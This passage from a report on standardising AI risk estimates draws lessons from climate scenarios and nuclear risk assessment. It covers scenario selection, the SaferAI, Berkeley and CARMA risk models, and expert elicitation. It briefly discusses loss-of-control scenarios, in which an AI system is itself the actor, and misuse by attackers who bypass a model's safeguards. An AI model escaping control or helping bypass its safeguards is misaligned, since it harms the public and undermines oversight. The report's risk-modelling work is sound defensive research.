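| Very Low | As close to 1.5°C as plausible | −6 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

Van Vuuren and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios because, they explain, the available methods rest on subjective judgements that many researchers do not share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they acknowledge that this is also a subjective judgement. They warn readers not to treat the Medium scenario as the most likely outcome, and accept that the real future may fall outside the range of scenarios.

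AI developers could follow this example only in part. Climate researchers use scenarios to estimate how much the planet will warm if emissions follow a given path. Developers could likewise publish the chance that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it, and leave estimating the number of attempts to somebody better informed, such as an intelligence agency. Those figures would be comparable, but nobody could use them to calculate expected yearly harm, or check them against a yearly limit in deaths or dollars, without an estimate of how often attacks are attempted.

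### How a worst case became a forecast

CMIP5 had only one very high scenario without climate policy, RCP8.5. According to climatechange.ie's *CMIP6*, many researchers used it as their only no-policy baseline and often called it "business as usual", although it was close to a worst case even among no-policy futures. Under its successor, SSP5-8.5, yearly CO2 emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes in 2100, roughly three times today's level. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions that high implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly.

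Critics think the damage was extensive. *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*, a post about the new scenarios, argues that researchers published a great many studies based on implausible scenarios, that the media amplified them, and that governments built the scenarios into policy and regulation, all on "a foundation of sand". When everyone uses the same bad scenario, their studies can agree closely on the consequences of something very unlikely to happen.

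Hausfather, who had co-written a critique of the extreme scenarios in 2020, replies that they always represented a worst case. SSP5-8.5 gives about 1.7°C more warming in 2100 than current policies do. He attributes about 0.7°C of that gap to real progress and the rest to the scenario never having been particularly likely. He thereby concedes much of the critics' case about how people used RCP8.5, but not that scientists were wrong to create it.

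An extreme scenario is useful because the climate may respond more strongly than expected, so dangerous warming could occur without extreme emissions. WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new, lower High scenario. Strong warming is also easier to distinguish from natural variation, whereas modellers need more repeated runs to tell the low scenarios apart.

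Much of the older research is also still usable. Suppose a study found that maize yields fall by a fifth when the world is 3°C warmer, and that RCP8.5 reaches 3°C in 2060. The finding about 3°C may still be right, even though the date is probably wrong. For this reason, the scientists in the Carbon Brief article recommend reporting results by warming level, although some effects also depend on how quickly the world warms.

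The critics are right that the scenario was mislabeled, but the defenders have the better argument on whether it should have existed. CMIP5 made this mistake easy by giving researchers who wanted a no-policy future only one extreme scenario and no probabilities. CMIP6 added SSP3-7.0, a scenario in the middle of the no-policy range, and CMIP7 has dropped no-policy baselines.

Journalists might report the result of a severe biological reference scenario for AI as what a developer expects to happen, while a developer might present a low result on a mild scenario as proof that its system is safe. Each scenario should be labeled as a typical case or a stress test and include at least a rough range for how often anyone would attempt it.

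### Choosing reference scenarios for AI

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, gives the most detailed published method for choosing AI scenarios. It describes each possible attack by its actor, target and vector (the method of attack). It takes these categories from existing lists so that others can repeat the selection. For cyberattacks, the lists give 560 combinations, far too many to model.

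They remove unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence network, and favour those that have been common in the past. They then look for scenarios in which AI could make attacks more successful, more numerous, or possible for the first time. Looking for new attacks conflicts with favouring common ones, so they include a few novel elements.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method with four cybersecurity experts and produced nine scenarios. They grade attackers on a scale from the research organisation RAND, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states).

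| Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Businesses with money or data | Deceptive emails that trick staff into paying |
| OC2 | Businesses with money or data | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data for extortion |
| OC2 | Businesses with money or data | Deceptive emails and password-stealing software, to gain access |
| OC3 | Businesses with money or data | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
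| OC3 | Small businesses | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen data |
| OC3 | Large businesses | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen data |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Moving from office computers to industrial controls, then sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Moving from office computers to industrial controls, then sabotage |
| OC5 | Government and defence | Espionage with software that keeps changing its form |

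The scenarios pair small and large targets to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on better-defended victims.

A different team following the same rules could easily have chosen nine different scenarios. Murray and colleagues sorted the possible targets into four groups, but the final list includes no scenario from one of them, transport and emergency services. A developer would therefore not get a higher score if its system were unusually good at disrupting ambulance dispatch. The team also kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help noticeably, but when it later modeled the nine, it found no added risk from the AI then available in two of them.

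The cyber team breaks a scenario into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts hackers' techniques under 14 aims, or tactics, such as getting initial access, moving through a network and stealing data. Developers who use it mean the same thing by "lateral movement", but the catalogue does not specify which tactics a particular attack needs. The team leaves out a tactic if failing at it would not stop the attack, and sometimes leaves out evading defences because other steps already account for it. Another team might include that step, multiply by one more probability and get a lower estimate, so a reference scenario should also list its tactics.

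Biological weapons and loss of control have no such catalogue. MITRE can describe what hackers do because hackers attack constantly, whereas biological attacks are very rare. A detailed public list of the steps in making a weapon could also help someone make one. A biological catalogue might have to publish only broad stages, such as acquisition, production and release, and share the details only with vetted assessors.

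Loss of control fits the scheme less well because the AI system is itself the actor, and nobody has a record of targets and methods to draw on. Murray and colleagues note that such scenarios also have no ordinary baseline, since the harm could not happen without the AI. Scenario writers would instead have to specify details such as the task people gave the system, the accounts and equipment it could use, and who was watching it.

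### One scenario, specified loosely and tightly

Suppose developers agree to analyse this scenario: "A criminal group uses the AI system in a ransomware attack on a company." Each could do so honestly and still estimate something different from the others.

A precise version of the scenario, with invented numbers, could specify experienced criminal groups attacking small companies. The groups make 2,000 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $500,000. Without generative AI, 4% of attempts succeed. One developer estimates that its system raises this to 6%, so the system adds 2,000 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $20 million, in losses a year. The table changes one element of this version at a time to another reasonable reading of the loosely worded sentence.

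| Element | Tight version | Another fair reading | Added harm under that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Groups of about ten experienced hackers | Lone amateurs: 20,000 attempts, success rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, $50,000 each | $2m |
| Target | Companies with fewer than 250 staff | Large companies: 200 attempts, success rises from 1% to 2%, $20m each | $40m |
| Access | Paid account, up to 100 million tokens per attack | Free account with a low limit: success rises only to 4.5% | $5m |
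| Safeguards | As released | Removed: success rises to 9% | $50m |
| Period | First year after release | First three years | $60m |
| Baseline | No generative AI | Attackers already use a free AI model: 5.5% succeed without the new system | $5m |
| Unit of harm | Ransom, repairs and lost business | Ransom only: $100,000 per success | $4m |

For the same system and the same sentence, a developer that used the free-AI baseline and counted only ransoms would report $1 million, while one that removed the safeguards and looked three years ahead would report $150 million.

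The scenario should not set how much the system raises the success rate or how well its safeguards work, since a regulator wants to compare developers on those. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to a system's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by modifying a freely available model. That is reasonable for estimating what a given level of ability could do, but comparing developers on that basis would give none of them credit for good safeguards. Running each scenario twice, with the safeguards as released and with none, would show both what the system can do and how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

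Even the tight version does not specify whether victims keep backups offline or how often they pay, just as the hydrogen exercise did not specify the strength of the walls. Scenario writers could find many of these gaps by asking several teams to analyse a draft, and then specify any facts the teams had assumed differently.

### What a fixed list leaves out

According to Jackson and colleagues, the total from any list of scenarios is a lower bound, and nobody has objective criteria for deciding when a list is long enough. The list will probably miss a larger share of some systems' risk than of others', so comparing their totals could be misleading. Suppose system A adds $100 million of expected harm a year and the list captures 80% of it, while system B adds $300 million and the list captures only 20%. The common scenarios would give $80 million for A and $60 million for B, wrongly ranking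 A as riskier. The list is most likely to understate the risk of systems with unusual abilities, which are also the ones that regulators most need to know about.

A fixed list also directs attention to the scenarios on it, as Dennis Bley warned about reactors. Developers would build tests and safeguards for those scenarios and have less time and money to look for others.

One remedy is to require each developer to add scenarios it chooses based on what is unusual about its system. CMIP already combines a compulsory core with optional projects. The added scenarios would not be directly comparable at first, but other developers could analyse the most worrying ones, and the best could join the common list. These additions would need limits. In CMIP6, 22 specialised projects sent requests to the modelling groups, and Dunne and colleagues report that the groups found the load heavy. For CMIP7,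 the organisers have chosen a smaller set of optional priority experiments and let the other projects keep their own timetables.

Developers could also search for scenarios systematically. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system. The method should find scenarios that a list based on past attacks would miss. Murray and colleagues object that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. That would be a serious problem for a list that everyone has to analyse, but a smaller one for a developer looking for a few additions.

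Scheduled revision is the other main reply. CMIP replaces its scenarios every six or seven years, and even that schedule has caused problems. Modellers began producing the CMIP6 scenarios in 2015, and by the time the last climate runs finished in 2020, the first five years they projected had already passed. AI changes much faster. Within 2025, Anthropic's models went from solving about 20% to about 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that Murray and colleagues use. A list of AI scenarios would probably need reviewing at least twice a year, and also whenever an incident fitted none of them. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

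Frequent revision of the scenarios makes it harder to compare this year's systems with last year's. CMIP preserves some continuity by keeping its core experiments largely the same from phase to phase. Researchers can also isolate the effect of a revision afterwards. Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each of the last four generations through the same simple climate model and got 4.6°C, 4.9°C, 4.6°C and 3.3°C of warming in 2100. Because the model was the same each time, the drop in the latest figure came from the scenario, not from a change in climate models. AI developers could analyse one older system under both the old and new scenario lists to measure how much the revision alone changed the estimate.

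### What climate modellers can check

Climate modellers can test their models against more than 150 years of observations, which is how they discovered that the models that projected the most warming were probably wrong. Observations also expose errors that most models share, which modellers might otherwise miss because the models agree. Dunne and colleagues report that in recent decades the western Pacific has warmed faster than usual and the eastern Pacific has cooled slightly, while the models on average show the opposite pattern.

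AI risk models have no comparable record of catastrophes to be checked against, but cybercrime allows some checking. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, modelers will know that something is wrong. But reported losses vary widely between sources, and public records of software vulnerabilities typically do not show whether an attacker used AI, according to Jackson and colleagues. As more attackers adopt AI, it also becomes harder to determine how successful they would have been without it.

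The atmosphere follows the same physical laws whatever scientists publish about it, but attackers adapt, so a cyber scenario that closely matched last year's attacks could be a poor guide to next year's.

Suppose ten developers ran the same biological scenario, and two estimated a risk a hundred times higher than the rest. Those two might have made a mistake, or they might be the only ones who noticed a real danger. A regulator could not weight the estimates by past performance, as the IPCC did. It would have to find which steps in the risk models caused the difference and pay for experiments on those steps, such as a trial of whether novices with AI help can complete a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty.

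## Shared risk models for AI misuse

A regulator can find where two developers' estimates diverge only if both have written down the steps of the attack and quantified each one. Three published methods could give developers a common way to do this. SaferAI has a six-step method for estimating yearly harm. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) has adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI.

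### From test scores to yearly harm

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI divide the work as follows:

1. Choose scenarios by actor, target and method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into parameters that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the parameters for attackers without useful AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as test scores, that analysts use to set the parameters.
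5. Estimate how each parameter changes as its indicator rises.
6. Combine the parameters by simulation.

The parameters are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage per success. Attackers and attempts are separate parameters because AI can both draw in new attackers and let existing ones work faster.

Breaking a risk model into more steps does not always improve it. An expert who estimates whether a state-backed team could get into a network can draw on everything they know about such teams. If analysts instead ask only about particular techniques, they will miss some routes into the network, and each expert may imagine a different version of the attack.

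Analysts must also decide how to combine the probabilities of an attacker's actions. Suppose two independent actions have success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If the attacker needs both to succeed, the overall probability is 0.06. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 0.44. If the attacker must pick one, it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Two teams could therefore agree on both inputs and still produce estimates that differ sevenfold. Analysts often add a small "leak" probability for routes that nobody listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which tends to make their estimates too low.

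For the baseline, the team assumes attackers whose AI could not solve even the easiest test task, and it relies mostly on data from before criminals widely used AI. An outside expert reviews each baseline. To check that one reviewer was reading critically, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he reviewed the estimates carefully, but it does not show that the other nine were right.

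The indicators are mostly benchmarks, because trials with human participants are expensive and their results soon go out of date. For cyberattacks, the team considered 24 benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each parameter depends on only one of these benchmarks.

To connect benchmark scores with parameters, the team ranks a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five. For each task, it then asks experts what value a parameter would have if that task were the hardest the attackers' AI could reliably solve. A curve through the answers gives a parameter value for any system, including future ones. Developers who used the same curves would only have to run the benchmark, so their own opinions about attackers could not affect the result.

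The table applies this to the invented ransomware scenario in which criminals make 2,000 attempts a year and 4% succeed without AI. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded.

| Parameter | No AI | AI that solves three of five tasks | AI that solves all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
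| Chance of then spreading | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Chance of then doing damage | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Damage per success | $0.5m | $0.6m | $0.8m |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$40m** | **$108m** | **$960m** |

The weaker AI system raises no parameter by more than a quarter, but expected harm grows 2.7-fold because the increases multiply. A developer that accounted only for the higher chance of success would report expected harm of $60 million instead of $108 million.

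Experts give a best guess and a range for each parameter. A program fits a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, to each probability. It fits a related distribution to each quantity, with a mean of (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. If the best guess for the number of groups is 110 and the range is 90 to 250, the mean is 130, so multiplying the best guesses would give the wrong total.

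The program then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The results form a range for expected harm.

That range reflects the experts' uncertainty about average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. If experts were certain of a 0.2% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, the simulation would return $20 million every time, and the result would not show that such a disaster was possible. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme events separately. Regulators concerned with single disasters, which California's and New York's laws address, would need that extra model.

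### Results for nine cyber scenarios

In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur email fraud to state espionage. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to supply about 50 estimates, twice. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

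The study compared attackers without useful AI, attackers with AI as capable as the best of October 2025, and attackers whose AI could solve the hardest tasks used from both benchmarks. With the October 2025 AI, expected harm rose in seven scenarios and fell in two. It was higher again with the most capable AI. The causes varied a lot, as these four scenarios show for the October 2025 level:

| Scenario | Expected harm | Chance of success | Number of attacks |
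|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, payment fraud by email | Largest rise of the nine | Up | One of the two largest rises |
| Small groups, theft of data using bought passwords | Up | No improvement | One of the two largest rises |
| Ransomware against large companies | Down | Up | Little change in number of attackers |
| State espionage | Down | Down | Down |

The team measured each factor's contribution to a change by taking the logarithm of the factor's growth, which makes the contributions add up. In the invented ransomware example, the higher chance of success accounts for about 41% of the 2.7-fold growth, extra attempts per group for 22%, and extra groups and higher damage for 18% each. No factor dominated across the nine real scenarios, and some factors that mattered most in one scenario were insignificant in another or reduced the risk. Attempts per attacker were never the largest driver,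 because the simulated experts predicted that criminals would run short of infrastructure and attract the police.

These differences are a good reason to model the whole chain. A developer that tested only whether its system makes attacks more likely to succeed would have found no problem in the password scenario, even though expected harm rose.

The study found no clear sign that AI led ransomware groups to shift to larger companies. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew faster at large sites than at small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew more slowly.

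The two falls in expected harm probably reflect the method more than the effect of AI. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Such ranges can lower the estimated risk even when the best guess rises. For example, suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 50 to 600 and is most likely 100, so its mean is 175. If an expert thinks AI raises the most likely value to 110, with a range from 80 to 160, the mean falls to 113.

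The choice of experts mattered even more. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated experts'. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70% lower. If all three were 70% lower, their product would be about 1/37 as large.

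The study's intervals cover only the middle half of the simulated values. For the human experts, a minority of very high values pulled the mean above the whole interval. In almost every scenario, the range widened as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and think the comparisons between scenarios and steps are more useful.

### A network for setting thresholds

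Developers' cyber thresholds generally give only a yes-or-no answer about whether an AI system has crossed them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from a Berkeley team, proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a system has crossed a threshold.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables pointing to it. The Berkeley team sketches one for phishing, in which the AI's skill with language and the quality of email filters, among other things, affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. They do not calculate a risk with it, but a two-variable version with invented numbers shows how it would work:

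| Chance that the employee opens the message | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 20% | 5% |
| Expert-quality message | 40% | 10% |

Suppose 60% of companies have strong filters and analysts estimate a 50% chance that the AI system can write expert-quality messages. The chance that an employee opens a message is then 16.5%. If tests show that the system can write at expert quality, that chance rises to 22%. If every company then installed a strong filter, it would fall to 10%. Analysts can also reason backward from an outcome. If they learned only that an employee had opened a message, they would raise the probability that the system can write at expert quality from 50% to 67%.

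Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but a simplified one built to calculate the overall chance of a successful attack. The Berkeley proposal would include defenders, combine many kinds of evidence, and let analysts estimate which change would do most to bring a system's risk back below the intolerable level. It would also need far more numbers, since a variable that depends on five others, each with four possible states, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. The network could not determine how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues call a question for society.

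### Risk in bands

CARMA's method, by Wisakanto and colleagues, begins with a systematic search for hazards, which makes it useful for finding scenarios nobody has listed. It covers harm from an AI system's incompetence as well as from its capabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, assessors take each harmful path and multiply the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that harm follows. They place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude, and the two together give one of ten risk levels. Jackson and colleagues add that assessors record their assumptions and collect the levels in a report card, with estimates for each category of hazard.

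Bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they make similar systems hard to compare. If each band covers a factor of ten and one system is three times as risky as another, the two would land in the same band about half the time, depending on where the band edges fall. The rest of the time they would land in adjacent bands and look as different as two systems with a tenfold gap.

| Method | Question it answers best | Result |
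|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's six steps | How much yearly harm would AI add to a known kind of attack, and at which step? | Dollars a year, with a range |
| Berkeley's Bayesian network | Given all the evidence, how likely is it that a system has crossed a threshold? | A probability |
| CARMA's adapted PRA | What could go wrong, including things nobody has listed, and roughly how bad would it be? | A level for each kind of hazard |

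Three teams could assess the same system and report an added harm of $68 million a year, a 12% chance of exceeding a threshold, and a risk level of six. Nobody could tell from these results whether the teams agreed. Converting the dollar figure into the probability would require knowing how the threshold is defined and how likely the extreme outcomes are. Converting either into a risk level would require knowing which of CARMA's hazards the dollar figure left out. If developers want comparable estimates, they have to agree on what to estimate before they choose a method.

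### Parameters that move together

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can give a badly wrong estimate when the same cause affects several steps. Suppose half of all companies are poorly defended, so that attackers have a 0.9 chance at each of four steps, and half are well defended, with a chance of 0.1. The average chance at each step is 0.5, and multiplying across four steps gives 0.0625. But the true average chance of completing all four steps is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) ÷ 2, or 0.33, which is about five times as high.

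Murray and colleagues avoid this error in principle by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. An attacker who has completed the first step is probably inside a poorly defended company, so the correct answers are 0.50, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90, which multiply to 0.33. The method does not assume that steps are independent, but it depends on experts remembering the condition each time they estimate a step.

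It does not fully account for links between the other parameters. If an attack becomes easier, more criminals will probably try it. Suppose there are either 100 groups that each have a 2% chance of success or 300 groups that each have a 10% chance, and both cases are equally likely. If each group makes one attempt, the average number of successes is 16. Multiplying the average number of groups, 200, by the average chance, 6%, gives only 12.

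Such links also widen the range of results. Suppose an estimate has four factors and experts are unsure of each by about a factor of two, or 0.3 on a base-10 log scale. A 90% interval runs from about a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it if the errors are independent, but from about a ninetieth to ninety times if they always go in the same direction. A developer that assumed independence could therefore report far too much confidence that its risk was under a limit.

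The six-step method reduces this problem in two ways. The simulation takes all its values from one expert at a time, so a pessimist's high estimates are used together. Most parameters also depend on the same two benchmarks, so they rise together as AI improves. Analysts could model the remaining links, but Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten possible pairs and ten have 45. With so little data, estimating every link could add more error than it removes.

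### Tests that everyone passes

A shared curve can distinguish two AI systems only while their scores differ. In the ransomware example, every system that solves all five tasks gets the same $960 million estimate, even if one of them can do far harder tasks. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that AI could not yet fully solve in 2025, when the best scores were about 60% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. AI has improved so much since then that their results for the most capable AI they considered are probably a better guide to today's systems than their results for the AI they labelled state of the art.

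The benchmarks also fit some scenarios poorly. Email fraud had the largest rise in expected harm. The simulated experts attributed this partly to AI's ability to write personal messages, which neither benchmark tests. Developers who used this risk model to compare their systems' contributions to email fraud would be comparing how well the systems solve hacking puzzles.

Harder tests would help, and workshop participants wanted developers to design them for particular scenarios and report the results in a standard form. However, each new test requires a new curve, and Murray and colleagues say one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

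### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Most AI risk models describe one attack on one kind of defence, but attackers and defenders both adapt. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal their data, but now increasingly just steals the data. A risk model that still multiplied by the chance of successful encryption would underestimate how often the group succeeds.

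Murray and colleagues left defenders' reactions out of their risk modeling because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They may be right for a year or so, but this omission also leaves out the help that an AI system gives defenders. In one experiment that the Berkeley team cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms. If one developer's system helped attackers and defenders equally and another's mostly helped attackers, a risk model without defenders could produce the same risk estimate for both.

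A Bayesian network can include defences, but it cannot contain loops in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. Analysts could represent these responses by adding separate variables for each month or by simulating individual attackers and defenders, but either approach would require many more uncertain numbers. It seems more practical to use a simple risk model and replace it frequently.

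### Checking a risk model without a catastrophe

Past events put some limits on probability estimates, even for very rare attacks. If a kind of attack has not happened in 30 years, its yearly probability was very likely below about one in ten. This limit rules out only the most alarming estimates, and it is based on a period when attackers mostly had no AI.

Analysts can learn more by testing parts of a risk model. Before a trial of whether AI helps novices complete a hacking task, they could publish the result their model predicts. Murray and colleagues hope to do this. They also predict that ransomware groups should attempt noticeably more attacks once AI solves all of BountyBench, which security companies could check. But if attempts rise, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed, because criminals' tactics are changing at the same time as AI.

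The Berkeley team suggests asking whether a network would have predicted known AI-assisted attacks from only the information available beforehand. Analysts can also vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes. If a parameter could be ten times higher without affecting a decision, they need not spend much on measuring it.

### One model or several

Participants at Jackson and colleagues' 22-person workshop increasingly agreed that the field needs several risk models rather than one standard model, partly because different models serve different purposes. A model for judging whether a system has crossed a threshold should be most accurate near that threshold, while a model for choosing safeguards must correctly represent how each safeguard interrupts an attack.

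The other reason is uncertainty about which structure is right. Analysts could average several models, but without past catastrophes to test them against, they would have to choose the weights by judgement. The result would also depend on how they averaged. If three models estimated yearly harm of $10 million, $30 million and $3 billion, the ordinary average would be about $1 billion, but an average on a log scale would be about $97 million. With a limit of $100 million, the system would fail using the ordinary average but pass using the log-scale one.

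Several risk models can produce comparable results if every developer uses the same set and publishes each result separately. This would take more work than using one risk model, but a regulator could see whether one AI system looked riskier than another under all of the risk models or only one.

### Use so far and beyond cyberattacks

No developer or regulator appears to have adopted any of the three methods as its standard, although Anterola and colleagues base their proposed common thresholds on the six-step method. Murray and colleagues have tested the six-step method in depth only on cyberattacks, but they believe it would also work for biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

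Others have made narrower estimates for other risks. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti that starts from a hypothetical test result, such as AI raising by ten percentage points the share of science students who could make a dangerous virus, and estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become. John Halstead and Righetti have made similar estimates for AI-enabled computer worms. Developers could use both as early versions of a shared model because they connect a possible test result to a harm. But there have been far fewer biological attacks than cyberattacks to use in estimating the steps in between.

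## Common protocols for questioning experts

When there are too few incidents to estimate a number for a risk model, analysts have to ask experts. They have to do this even for cyberattacks, which are common, because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no data connect an AI system's benchmark score to how much it helps real attackers. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements as probabilities and combining them. If every developer ran it differently, two could report different risks from the same system just because one held a meeting and the other sent out a questionnaire.

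### What a protocol settles

A protocol sets which experts answer, what evidence they see, how the questions are worded, whether the experts talk to one another, and how analysts combine the answers. Nuclear engineers were arguing about most of these choices by the early 1980s. According to a history by the NRC, they worried whether a panel represented its whole field, whether members gave their own views or their employers', and whether the panel had to agree. The worry about employers applies to AI too, since many suitable experts work for developers.

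The wording of a question can change what experts estimate. Murray and colleagues tie each question to the hardest test task the attackers' AI can solve, and they define "solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. Without that definition, one expert might assume the AI succeeds every time and another that it succeeds only occasionally.

Common protocols give every expert the same baseline figures, incident reports and similar past cases. This keeps experts from disagreeing merely because they have read different things, but any mistake in the shared material reaches all of them. A baseline figure can also cause anchoring, which is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees.

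### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s. In its usual form it has four steps:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, with anonymous reasons for them.
3. The experts revise their answers, and those far from the group explain why.
4. The organiser repeats this until the answers settle, and usually reports the median.

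Anonymity stops a famous or forceful expert from dominating, but experts can still move towards the median simply because it is the median. A narrower spread in the last round is therefore weak evidence that the group has become more accurate.

IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, is a shorter version that lets experts talk to each other. They answer alone, discuss their answers and reasons as a group, and then answer alone again. Analysts combine the second set of answers. The protocol does not require experts to agree.

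For each question in IDEA, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. They choose their own confidence level because people asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow.

Analysts then have to make the ranges comparable. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value lies between 10% and 30%. A simple rule stretches each side of the range by 90/60, which gives a 90% range of 5% to 35%. Murray and colleagues instead fit a probability distribution to each answer.

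### Weighting experts by their record

The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, tests how well experts estimate, which neither of the other two protocols does. It uses "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, experts give three values: one they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median estimate, and one they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

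If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the four resulting intervals about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the actual shares, s:

I = Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 2 × N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

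Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, the numbers of true answers in the four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives a score of 0.83. The second expert gives much narrower ranges, and the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten true answers fall outside ranges meant to contain 90% of them, and the score is 0.0018.

An expert can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke's method weights each expert by their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert whose calibration score is about 460 times another's gets about 230 times as much weight, even if the other's information score is twice as high. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

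Performance on seed questions gives developers a reason to weight experts unequally that does not depend on reputation or on whether developers like the answers. For AI, the seed questions could cover the results of unpublished trials in which novices try a laboratory task, or last quarter's ransomware figures. But an expert who estimates those well may still be poor at judging an unprecedented attack, and ten questions are a small sample for measuring accuracy.

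### Combining three answers

The choice of average alone can change a combined expert estimate more than eightfold. For example, three experts might estimate the chance that a novice could complete a step in making a weapon with an AI system's help at 0.1%, 1% and 40%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of these estimates divided by three, or 13.7%. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, or 1.6%.

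| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 80% | 27.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 0.16% |

The arithmetic mean is reasonable if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. It still reflects a high estimate that only one expert gives, but it lets one badly mistaken pessimist determine the result. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and their errors are multiplicative. It is very sensitive to low answers, and a single answer of 0% makes the combined estimate zero.

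The geometric mean has another defect. Applied to the chances of failure (99.9%, 99% and 60%), it gives 84%, but applied to the chances of success it gives 1.6%, and the two do not add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds solves this and gives a 1.9% chance of success. A protocol should specify the rule for combining answers before anyone sees them, because afterwards people will know which rule gives the result they want.

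### Two studies of earthquake hazard

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. EPRI worked with plant owners on its study. The US Geological Survey had prompted both studies by advising that an earthquake like the one in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might strike elsewhere on the eastern seaboard.

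The studies ranked the 56 sites they had in common in roughly the same order, but Livermore's estimates of the yearly chance of strong shaking were consistently higher. The gap between the mean estimates reached orders of magnitude, according to a National Research Council review. A regulator could have used either study to decide which plant to inspect first, but could not have used the two together to determine whether a particular plant was safe enough.

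The NRC's history describes how differently the two groups treated their experts:

| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
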